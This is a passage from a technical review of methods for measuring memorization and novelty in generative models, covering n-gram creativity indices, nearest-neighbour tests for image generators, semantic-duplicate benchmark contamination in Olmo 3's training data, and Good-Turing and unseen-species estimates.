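| | New 5-grams | Creativity Index (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Text A, one long match | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3.2 |
| Text B, many short matches | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7.35 |

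Text A is more original by 5-grams but much less original by the Creativity Index, which counts a long match against a text at every length from 5 to 12. Both teams could be right if post-training makes a model use fewer short familiar phrases but more long ones. The results from Anand and colleagues, described earlier, count against this explanation, because their post-trained models had fewer words in long matches than the models they started from. But those models were newer, and that search also left out post-training data.

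The result also depends on how much rewording the metric tolerates. When Lu and colleagues counted near-verbatim matches, the drop in the Creativity Index after post-training shrank from 30.1% to 8.9%. They suggest that post-training makes models' wording less varied by steering them towards a style that people prefer. If so, much of what models lose in post-training is variety of phrasing.

None of the three studies settles the question. Padmakumar and colleagues searched the right data, but they tested only one pair of models, and the biggest change was in poetry, the task closest to the format used in instruction tuning. Lu and colleagues covered three model families but searched a stand-in corpus. Davydov and colleagues provide the weakest evidence on this point, because the gap in their index makes the result they found more likely. A better test would apply all three metrics to the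 same outputs and search everything the models were trained on.

### The ratio test for image generators

Researchers who study image generators have measured distances to training examples for longer. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) describes nearest-neighbour comparison as the gold standard for detecting copies, though the method requires access to the full training set. Researchers can measure the distance between two images' embeddings, as with text, or between their pixels.

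How small a distance has to be to indicate copying varies from image to image. A picture of a clear sky is close to many training images without being a copy of any of them. A widely used test therefore compares two distances: *d*₁, from the generated image to its nearest training image, and *d*₂, from the generated image to its second nearest. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts an image as memorized if

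*d*₁ / *d*₂ < 1/3

An image with distances of 2 and 10 has a ratio of 0.2 and counts as memorized. A picture of the sky might have distances of 2.0 and 2.1, for a ratio of 0.95.

The cut-off is a convention, and *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used five values from 1/6 to 2/3. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, square the distances before taking their ratio. For distances of 2 and 5, the plain ratio is 0.4 and the squared ratio is 0.16, so only the squared ratio falls below a cut-off of 1/3.

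The choice of second neighbour matters too. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) studied a generator trained on pictures of cars and deer. Some car pictures had a deer as their second neighbour, which distorted the average distances, so the paper required the second neighbour to belong to the same class. Conclusions about trends seem less sensitive to such choices. The 2026 paper's results held at cut-offs of 1/6 and 1/12, and *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reached the same conclusions with the ratio test as with a measure based on distances to several neighbours.

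Duplicates in the training data are a more serious problem. If the training set contains two nearly identical copies of an image and the generator reproduces it, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both tiny and their ratio can be close to 1. The test can then miss the images that a generator is most likely to memorize. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead compared the nearest distance with the distances to 49 other close training images, so a single duplicate matters less. But two of the memorized images it found appeared more than 50 times in the training set. For such images, all 50 neighbours could be copies. The paper recommends removing duplicates before training.

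Web pages contain many repeated passages, so the ratio test would suit text poorly unless the corpus had been thoroughly deduplicated. The test also counts memorized outputs rather than the training examples behind them. A result of 10% on 1,000 outputs could mean that the generator copied a hundred different images once each or one image a hundred times.

### Comparing distances with held-out data

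Another approach makes the comparison with held-out examples. A generator that has learned the general pattern should produce examples about as far from the training set as the held-out ones are. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They measure the distance from each generated example to its nearest training example, do the same for each held-out example, and estimate

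Δ = the probability that a generated example is farther from the training set than a held-out one

Suppose three held-out examples are at distances of 4, 6 and 8 from their nearest training examples, and three generated ones are at distances of 3, 5 and 7. The generated example is farther away in three of the nine pairs, so Δ is 0.33. A value well below 0.5 suggests copying, and a value well above it suggests that the generator has learned the data poorly.

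Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, found that the image generator BigGAN produced images closer to its training images than the images in a separate test set were. The generated images nearest to the training set generally looked better than the farthest ones, but within the nearest fifth, Bai and colleagues saw no further improvement in quality as images got closer.

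Another version of the comparison divides each generated example's distance to the nearest training example by its distance to the nearest held-out example. A ratio below 1 means that the training example is closer, which looks like memorization. Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026), in *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, used this ratio on a model that generates sets of brain measurements. But their training set contained 80% of the data and the held-out set only 20%, so the nearest training example would tend to be closer even without memorization.

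The bias appears even with a perfect generator that has memorized nothing. Suppose there are 80 training examples and 20 held-out ones. Each of the 100 examples is equally likely to be the nearest one to a new output, so the nearest is a training example, and the ratio is below 1, for about 80% of outputs. For a language model, whose training corpus is vastly larger than any held-out set, the share would be close to 100%.

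Whitbread and colleagues corrected for this by sampling equal numbers of training and held-out examples within each group of people of the same sex and similar age. This made the comparison fair but discarded about three quarters of the training examples, so the test can't detect copies of those. Meehan and colleagues avoided this trade-off by measuring both sets of distances to the same complete training set. Davydov and colleagues did the same with model and human text, so corpus size does not bias their comparison in this way.

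### How an average hides exact copies

Even a fair comparison can miss a small number of copies. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, of which ten are exact copies of training images and the other 990 are as far from the training set as held-out images are. The copies are never farther away than a held-out image, and the others are farther away half the time, so

Δ = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495

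With 1,000 held-out images, random variation alone gives Δ a standard error of about 0.013. The result is only 0.4 standard errors below 0.5, so the test does not detect the ten exact copies, even though they could be a serious breach of privacy or copyright.

When the test is run on all the examples together, copying in one region can also cancel out poor learning in another. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Meehan and colleagues found one region where the generated images were far too close to the training set (8.5 standard errors below the expected distance) and another where they were too far away (3.3 standard errors above it). They therefore divide the examples into groups of similar items, run the test in each group and average the results.

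Averaging over the groups can bring the problem back. Suppose the 1,000 generated and 1,000 held-out images fall evenly into 50 groups, with 20 of each kind per group, and all ten copies are in one group. Half of that group's generated images are copies, so its Δ is about 0.25, which is 2.7 standard errors below 0.5. The average over all 50 groups is only about 0.05 standard errors below 0.5. Anyone looking for copies needs to see the results for individual groups and, above all, the smallest individual distances.

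### Removing an example and training again

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, object to nearest-neighbour tests on several grounds. Shifting an image by a few pixels can make its pixel distance from the original large, although a person would see the same picture. Embeddings reduce this problem but depend on the model that computes them. A small sample of outputs without close neighbours also doesn't show that the generator has memorized nothing, because it might reproduce a training image in the next sample.

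Their main objection is that closeness does not show how much a model depends on a particular training example. They propose to measure that dependence directly, by comparing the probability that a model gives an example when the example is in the training set with the probability when it is not:

memorization score = log *P*(*x* | all training data) − log *P*(*x* | all training data except *x*)

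A score of 0 means that removing the example makes no difference. For one handwritten digit, the log probability was about −97 with the digit in the training set and −178 without it. The score is therefore 81, so including the digit made it more than 10³⁵ times as probable. With the digit included, its probability was about average for images of the same number, so the trained model's probability for this image would not have looked suspicious.

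Training a new model for every example would take far too much computation, so van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten groups and trained ten models, each on all but one group. They did this for ten different splits, training 100 models in total. For each example, they then compared the models trained on it with those that were not. On about 163,000 photographs of faces, the resulting scores had no strong correlation with a nearest-neighbour ratio.

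Both measures could be valid despite the weak correlation, because they detect different things. The distance test detects outputs that resemble training examples, whatever the reason. The leave-one-out score detects examples that the model could not have learned from the rest of the data, even if they never appear in a sample of outputs. Duplicates also affect this score. If a training set contains two copies of an image, removing one may hardly change the model, so the score can be close to zero for an image that the model reproduces perfectly. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately leave this kind of memorization aside.

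The score could in principle apply to language models too, but even one training run for a large model is expensive. The deletion experiments described earlier are a similar but cheaper method, because they remove many passages at once and then retrain the model.

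## What the checks miss: paraphrases, translations and semantic duplicates

Changing two words in a 20-word question can hide it from a search for 8-grams. The question contains thirteen 8-grams, and each includes word 7 or word 14, so changing those two words alters them all. Hiding the question from a search for 13-grams takes only one change, because all eight of its 13-grams include word 10. In general, changing every *n*th word of an *N*-word text hides it from a search for n-grams, which takes *N*/*n* changes, rounded down.

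### How rewording, translation and renaming hide a copy

A thorough paraphrase changes far more than that. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword a GSM8K question about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The new version keeps the numbers and the answer, but the longest runs of words it shares with the 52-word original are four words long, such as "muffins for her friends".

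Translation removes nearly every shared run of text except names and numbers, so a check has to compare texts in the same language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's training data for Greek reasoning also contained English questions. They compared these with the English originals of their Greek mathematics test and found no shared 13-grams. Comparing only the Greek texts could have missed an English copy of a test question, which could have taught the model the answer to the Greek version.

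Renaming variables does the same to code. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) replaced recurring names in code fragments with random strings, then searched 100,000 snippets for each fragment's source using OLMoTrace's search method. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. OLMoTrace's method scored 0.26 on fragments of 7 tokens, 0.44 on 60 tokens and 0.67 on 480 tokens. Their own system scored 0.11, 0.90 and 0.99 at the same lengths.

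Short fragments rarely contain a renamed variable, so an exact search can still match them whole. In a longer fragment, every new name interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that occur in many files. Gurioli and colleagues' system uses embeddings to pick 100 candidates, then ranks them by how many very short runs of characters they share with the fragment, wherever those runs occur. A new name removes only the runs that contain it. The reported gap between this system and OLMoTrace is probably a little too large, because the figures for OLMoTrace come from renamed code, while those for Gurioli and colleagues' system come from a mixture of renamed and unchanged code. The researchers did not try to trace code that does the same job with different statements, because such code may have no single source.

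### Copies that survive a filter

Developers who delete matching text before training have the same problem. In the deletion experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues took 151,598 passages, each 50 tokens long, that a 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete, and removed exact copies of them from the training data. A new model trained on the remaining data still completed about 40% of the passages.

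The exact filter missed any copy that differed by even one token. Liu and colleagues picked some of the surviving passages at random, searched the original data for near-copies, and found some for every passage.

The strictest filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of just five tokens with one of the passages. This reduced the share of completed passages to about 1%. The passages still completed were mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data, could complete a growing share of these remaining passages. This suggests that a model can complete them without having memorized them.

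A 5-gram filter is unlikely to be a practical remedy for contamination, because so much ordinary text shares five tokens with some test question.

### Training on reworded test questions

Near-copies matter for benchmarks only if models can learn the answers from them. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can, by training small models on reworded or translated versions of entire tests and then testing them on the original questions. The table gives the percentage they answered correctly.

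| Test | Model | Before | After training on rewordings | After training on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 28.7 | 95.3 | – |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the programming language C) |

GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. All these models are now old, and the experiment was deliberately extreme, since the training data covered every test question and the models went through it 16 times on MMLU. The results show that a model can learn the answers from reworded questions, but we can infer little from them about how much ordinary training data raises scores.

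Yang and colleagues also compared ways of detecting the copies. They tested each method on 100 pairs of an original MMLU question and its rewording, mixed with 100 random pairs, and scored it by F1, where 1 is perfect. A search for 10-grams scored 0 on the rewordings, partly because their rewriting procedure rejected versions that such a search could still detect. An embedding model for English scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English rewordings, depending on the subject, but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. The most reliable method, which used embeddings to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge each pair, scored at least 0.94 in both languages. Random pairs are easy to rule out, though, so the test did not show how well GPT-4 handles two questions that are close in topic but need different answers.

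This method also found rewordings in public training data that nobody had planted. For example, the training portion of MATH contains the question "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?", and the test portion has the same question with "multiples of" instead of "divisible by". The method found such pairs for 79 of the 5,000 test questions. In a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, it found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

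### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two-stage method on far more text. They also defined semantic duplicates more broadly, to include problems that differ from the test items. A training problem counts as a duplicate if it is harder than the test problem and includes it, but not if it covers only part of the test problem.

Researchers searched about 250 GB of Olmo 3's training data, in five datasets, for semantic duplicates of problems from MBPP and from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. In each dataset, they used embeddings to find the 0.1% of items closest to each test problem. A Gemini model judged either the closest 100 of these or a random 100, and the pairs it accepted went through a second check. All 257 MBPP test problems had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems.

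Ai2 had already filtered Olmo 3's data with 13-grams. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. They also had a language model sort 1,200 of the MBPP pairs and all 1,150 CodeForces pairs by how the two items in each pair were related.

| Training item, compared with the test item | MBPP | CodeForces |
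|---|---|---|
| Almost the same words | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| Same problem in another programming language | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Same problem in another natural language | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Complementary problem, with essentially the same solution | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| More general problem that includes the test problem | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 42.9% | 63.2% |

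Word matching cannot find most of these pairs, but it is still standard practice. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published methods for nine model releases and found only one mention of a check based on meaning, in the Gemini 2.5 report, which gave no details. The November 2026 scan in *K2-Horizon* also relies on word matching.

### How far to trust the judge

The prevalence figures depend on the model that judged the pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this model by labelling about 20 pairs of each type by hand and having the model judge each pair ten times.

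On MBPP, the judge missed 16.5% of the duplicates in which the training problem was the more general one, and it accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. On CodeForces, it missed 30.4% of such duplicates. It accepted 4.3% of the pairs in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem, and none of the pairs that were unrelated or merely shared a technique. Because the judge missed more than it wrongly accepted, Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are too low.

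That doesn't necessarily follow for a figure that counts items with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated candidates for 99% of test items. The second check should have removed many such errors. False positives cannot explain the MBPP result, because the single closest candidate was a duplicate for 90% of the problems.

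The CodeForces figure is less reliable. The closest candidate was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems, and the researchers confirmed about 2.5 duplicates per problem after judging at least 100 candidates for each. Even a 1% false-positive rate would add about one false duplicate per 100 candidates. The hand-labelled sample had only 46 CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or merely shared a technique, which is too few to rule out a rate that low. But the judge also missed many real duplicates, which would make the true figure higher. The standard was also looser for CodeForces, where a training problem passed the final check if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem.

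For MBPP, the researchers told the judge to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions, so some of the duplicates it accepted would fail MBPP's tests. One, a function for the volume of a sphere, gives wrong results because it multiplies by 4/3 in a C-style language, where integer division makes that 1. Another sorts a dictionary in the opposite order to MBPP's own solution. A model could still learn the general method from either, but calling them duplicates wrongly suggests that they contain the correct answer.

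### Why high similarity is not proof

Without a judge, embeddings would be a poor test for duplicates. In Olmo 3's data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it was only 60% to 85%.

Part of the problem is that embeddings capture topic and format as well as content. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an earlier version of the paper, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for items similar to those in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who owns or does what. Apart from real duplicates, most of the closest matches were puzzles of the same kind that were much too easy to be comparable.

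No single cut-off for embedding similarity works for all subjects. Yang and colleagues found that the embeddings of different MMLU questions are much more similar in abstract algebra than in sociology. A cut-off of 0.4 would flag many unrelated pairs of algebra questions, while a cut-off of 0.8 would avoid this but miss rewordings of sociology questions.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

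Finding duplicates does not show that they affect scores. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark for a similar ability to see whether any gain extended to it.

The researchers ran the experiment with ZebraLogic, MBPP and MuSR. The MuSR items were long murder mysteries with two suspects. They used language models to make the semantic duplicates, for example by generating a new story from the logic behind a mystery or by writing a different Python solution. For comparison, they trained the model on items from its own training data that had similar embeddings to the test items but were not duplicates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Rows without duplicates have one score for the test.

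| Test | Further training on | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
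| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by more than 20 points, as much as exact copies did. The gain was just as large on the half of the test that had no duplicates, so the model had become better at MuSR mysteries in general and was not simply recalling particular ones. Mysteries from the same generator that duplicated nothing in the test might have helped just as much.

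The score also depended on which model wrote the worked answers in the training data. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for the results above. In a shorter training run, exact copies raised the score to 87.1 with answers from Claude and 82.5 with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

Semantic duplicates do not always help. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases had almost no effect, and duplicates that combined paraphrasing with shuffled clues and new categories lowered the score by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that these changes moved the puzzles and their worked answers too far from the originals.

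On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the problems mainly improved scores on that half, which looks like memorization. Training on semantic duplicates of the same half improved scores on both halves. The gain on the other half was 7.2 points, about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so it could be due to chance.

### How shallow the gains were

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, and they conclude that the gains they observed were mostly shallow. The control benchmarks are the weakest part of the evidence for this conclusion. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mystery stories, on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so a modest improvement in reasoning may not have shown up in its score. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which contains school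 science questions and has little in common with logic grids.

HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the best match because both tests use short Python problems. It was also the only control whose score moved, rising from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates. This rise in the most informative control is evidence against the conclusion that the gains were shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that flat control scores are only weak evidence against transfer, and they recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

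Earlier contamination also makes the two halves harder to compare. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic items, and its training corpus contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem. Many items in the halves meant to be unseen therefore had copies or semantic duplicates in the training data before the experiment began. A word-for-word check against ZebraLogic would have found the exact copies, so catching them did not require better paraphrase detection.

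### A more realistic dose

A model that trains on little except duplicates may learn more from them than one that meets them among ordinary data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated a natural rate. For a typical MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were semantic duplicates:

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

At that rate, the 2 million example answers in Olmo 3's post-training data would include about 800 duplicates of each MBPP item.

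They then applied the rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into the training data, making up 500 of its 10,000 examples. They trained a second model with four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a third on clean data. Each model went through its data ten times. The table shows the scores on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the training data.

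| Model | Before | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Compared with training on clean data, training on data with semantic duplicates of some mysteries raised all three models' scores by 13 to 17 points on those mysteries and by 10 to 11 points on the others.

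The Olmo result is the least reliable. After five passes through the data, the clean run scored 57.4% and the run with semantic duplicates scored 56.5%. The clean run then fell to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give. The final score of the run with duplicates is only 5 points above the clean run's earlier score. The two Qwen models don't have this problem, since their clean runs stayed well above their starting scores. But Alibaba has not released their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included similar mysteries.

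The statistical test compares scores question by question, which shows whether the gap could depend on the choice of questions, but not how much the score would change if the researchers repeated the training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a larger Qwen model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, and its scores on their Greek test varied by 7.7 points. In the MuSR experiment, though, all three models gained by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

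The bigger weakness is that the rate of four in 10,000 is an estimate for MBPP's simple Python exercises, which have obvious counterparts all over the web. MuSR's long murder mysteries don't have such counterparts, and the search found none. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as heavily duplicated as MBPP, for instance because a developer generated synthetic training data in its style. It does not show that MuSR scores are inflated in practice.

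### Leaked tests or ordinary teaching material

Many of the duplicates are things anyone learning to program would study. Someone can write a function for the volume of a sphere without having heard of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues noted in the earlier version of their paper that semantic duplicates can arise when different people independently invent similar examples. On this view, such material is a proper part of a model's training, and counting it as contamination would penalize the model for competence in the subject.

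The breakdown of the pairs supports this objection. The training item was the same problem, whether in similar words, a paraphrase or another language, in only about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the CodeForces pairs. In one of the other MBPP pairs, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any substring of a binary string. The training problem is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. A programmer can turn the first problem into the second by counting each zero as 1 and each one as −1. Seeing this is arguably the hard part of the test problem, and the training item does not reveal it.

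*Silicon Bureaucracy* takes the opposite position.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data count as contamination if they can point a model towards the correct answer. That definition covers reworded test questions, but it is broad enough to cover a good textbook as well.

The choice between these views depends on what the score is meant to show. If a developer claims that a model can write common Python functions, it doesn't matter that the model learned from similar ones. But a semantic duplicate weakens a claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, even if nobody leaked the test, because the problem was not unfamiliar. The MBPP results therefore make it a poor measure of how Olmo 3 handles new problems, though they are not evidence of a leak. CodeForces is a more serious case because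 competition problems are supposed to be new to the people who attempt them. However, its 76% figure is less certain than the one for MBPP, and nearly two thirds of the pairs behind it share an algorithm rather than a problem.

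## Estimating what a sample has not shown: unseen-species statistics

The searches and distances described so far measure how new a particular text is. Unseen-species statistics can instead estimate, from the corpus itself, how much new material to expect in an ordinary text. They treat each occurrence of a species (a distinct word, for instance) as one draw. If the species are letters, the word "bananas" is seven draws from four species. The letter "a" occurs three times, "n" twice, and "b" and "s" once each. Species that occur only once are called singletons.

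### The Good-Turing estimate

The usual estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next draw is a new species, dates from 1953, when I. J. Good published work he had done with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. It has a simple derivation:

1. Set aside one of the *N* draws in the sample.
2. Check whether its species occurs among the other *N* − 1 draws. If it doesn't, this draw would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. That happens exactly when the species is a singleton.
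3. Do the same for every draw, and work out the share that would have been new.

That share is the number of singletons, *n*₁, divided by the sample size:

missing mass ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

For "bananas", the estimate is 2/7, or 29%. Because each draw is compared with *N* − 1 others instead of *N*, the estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/*N*.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate an error bound that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ,

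|missing mass − *n*₁/*N*| ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *N*)

Setting γ to 0.05 gives the error that the estimate will stay within at least 95% of the time.

| Draws | Maximum error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The bound holds for every possible distribution of species, so the actual error is usually smaller. But the guarantee could improve only to a limit, because *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error on the hardest distributions is at least about 0.608/*N*. With 10,000 draws, that means a typical error of at least about 0.8 percentage points.

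An estimate of zero therefore does not show that nothing is missing. If 1,000 draws contain no singletons, the bound still allows a missing mass of up to 16%. Very small samples can also make the estimate too high. Ten draws from 30 equally likely answers are all different about 18% of the time. The estimate is then 100%, although the 20 unseen answers have a combined probability of 67%.

### Forecasting a larger sample

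In 1956, Good and Toulmin extended the idea from the next draw to a whole further sample. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) derives Good and Toulmin's formula as follows. Suppose a species turns up at random, on average λ times in a sample of the original size, and the further sample is *t* times as large. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such random events, the original sample misses the species with probability e^(−λ), and the further sample contains it with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two gives the probability that the species is a new discovery, and adding these products over all species gives the expected number of discoveries.

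Nobody knows the value of λ for each species, but the formula can do without it. The second probability can be written as a series:

1 − e^(−λ*t*) = λ*t* − (λ*t*)²/2! + (λ*t*)³/3! − …

After multiplication by e^(−λ), the first term is *t* × λe^(−λ), and λe^(−λ) is the probability of seeing the species exactly once in the original sample. The next term is *t*² times the probability of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Added up over all species, these probabilities are the expected numbers of species seen once, twice, three times and so on. Replacing them with the observed numbers *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and so on gives the forecast:

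new species ≈ *n*₁*t* − *n*₂*t*² + *n*₃*t*³ − …

For a single further draw, *t* is 1/*N* and the later terms are usually negligible, which leaves the Good-Turing estimate.

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, repeat the best-known example. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on up to six species that he caught 15 times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. The further sample would be as large as the first, so *t* is 1 and the forecast is

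118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75

This is the 255 species he caught an odd number of times minus the 180 he caught an even number of times.

Efron and Thisted approximate the standard error for *t* = 1 by the square root of the number of species observed. Corbet's table contains 435 species, which gives a standard error of about 21. For one more year (*t* = 0.5), the forecast is 45 new species, which leaves 30 for the year after. Discoveries slow because the remaining unseen species are increasingly rare.

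### Why long forecasts explode

If Corbet had planned four more years, *t* would be 2, and each successive term would be multiplied by a higher power of 2. The sum would be 8,388 new species. Leaving out the last term changes the sum to −188,220. Both answers are absurd, since four years should yield at most twice as many new species as two.

The formula is still right on average, but its variance is enormous. The last term multiplies the number of species caught 15 times by 2¹⁵, so one more species caught 15 times would raise the forecast by 32,768. Stopping the sum early at a fixed point doesn't fix this, because the last term kept can still dominate.

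Efron and Thisted's remedy is to average the forecasts from many stopping points. Stopping after an odd number of terms tends to make the forecast too high, and stopping after an even number tends to make it too low, so the errors largely cancel. Orlitsky and colleagues describe the method as tossing a coin *k* times, with a probability of heads of 1/(1 + *t*), and stopping the sum after as many terms as there are heads. The forecast is the average over all possible outcomes, which is the same as multiplying the *i*th term by the probability of getting at least *i* heads.

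Orlitsky and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the number of tosses, *k*. For the 2,029 butterflies in Corbet's table and *t* = 2, the rule gives *k* = 7.

| Times caught | Species | Original term | Probability of enough heads | Smoothed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 236 | 94.1% | 222.2 |
| 2 | 74 | −296 | 73.7% | −218.0 |
| 3 | 44 | 352 | 42.9% | 151.1 |
| 4 | 24 | −384 | 17.3% | −66.5 |
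| 5 | 29 | 928 | 4.5% | 42.0 |
| 6 | 22 | −1,408 | 0.7% | −9.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 2,560 | 0.05% | 1.2 |
| 8 to 15 | 104 | 6,400 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 435 | 8,388 | | 122 |

The smoothed forecast of 122 is plausible but less certain than the forecast for two years. Efron and Thisted's formula gives a standard error of about 43, which doesn't include any bias from the smoothing. The forecast also depends on the number of tosses. It is 136 with eight tosses and 153 with nine.

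### How far ahead a sample can forecast

For 40 years, the smoothed method had no guarantee of accuracy beyond *t* = 1. Orlitsky and colleagues proved one. A further sample of *nt* draws can contain at most *nt* new species, so they measure the error as a fraction of that maximum. Whatever the distribution of species, the mean squared error of a suitably smoothed forecast is at most a constant times

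*n*^(−1/*t*)

With a million draws, this expression is 0.001 for a further sample twice as large as the original, 0.06 for one five times as large and 0.25 for one ten times as large. Always guessing *nt*/2, whatever the data, also keeps the error to at most 0.25, so the guarantee is worthless for a further sample ten times as large.

They also proved that no other method can extend the range by more than a constant factor. Reliable forecasts reach only about log *n* times the size of the original sample, so doubling the range requires squaring the sample size. For example, the expression has the same value for a thousand draws at *t* = 2 as for a million draws at *t* = 4.

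The limit comes from very rare species. Efron and Thisted imagine that Shakespeare knew a million extra words, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a text a million times as long as his known works. On average, his known works would contain only one of these words, so the word counts would be almost the same whether or not the other 999,999 existed. But a long enough further sample would contain most of them.

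Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 distinct words, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. Of the distinct words, 14,376 occur once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted estimated that an equally large body of newly discovered work would contain 11,430 words that do not appear in the known works, with a standard error of 178. The uncertainty grows quickly for larger discoveries, for which they calculated the lowest and highest expected numbers of new words that were roughly consistent with the counts.

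| Size of the new work, relative to the known works | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |

The lower bound levels off at about 35,000, which is their cautious estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew but didn't use. There is no upper bound on that number.

A model that fits the observed counts well doesn't remove the uncertainty. Fisher proposed a formula for how common different species are, and it fits Shakespeare's counts almost perfectly. It forecasts 57,704 new words at *t* = 10, but it also implies that his vocabulary was infinite, so it must eventually fail, as Efron and Thisted point out.

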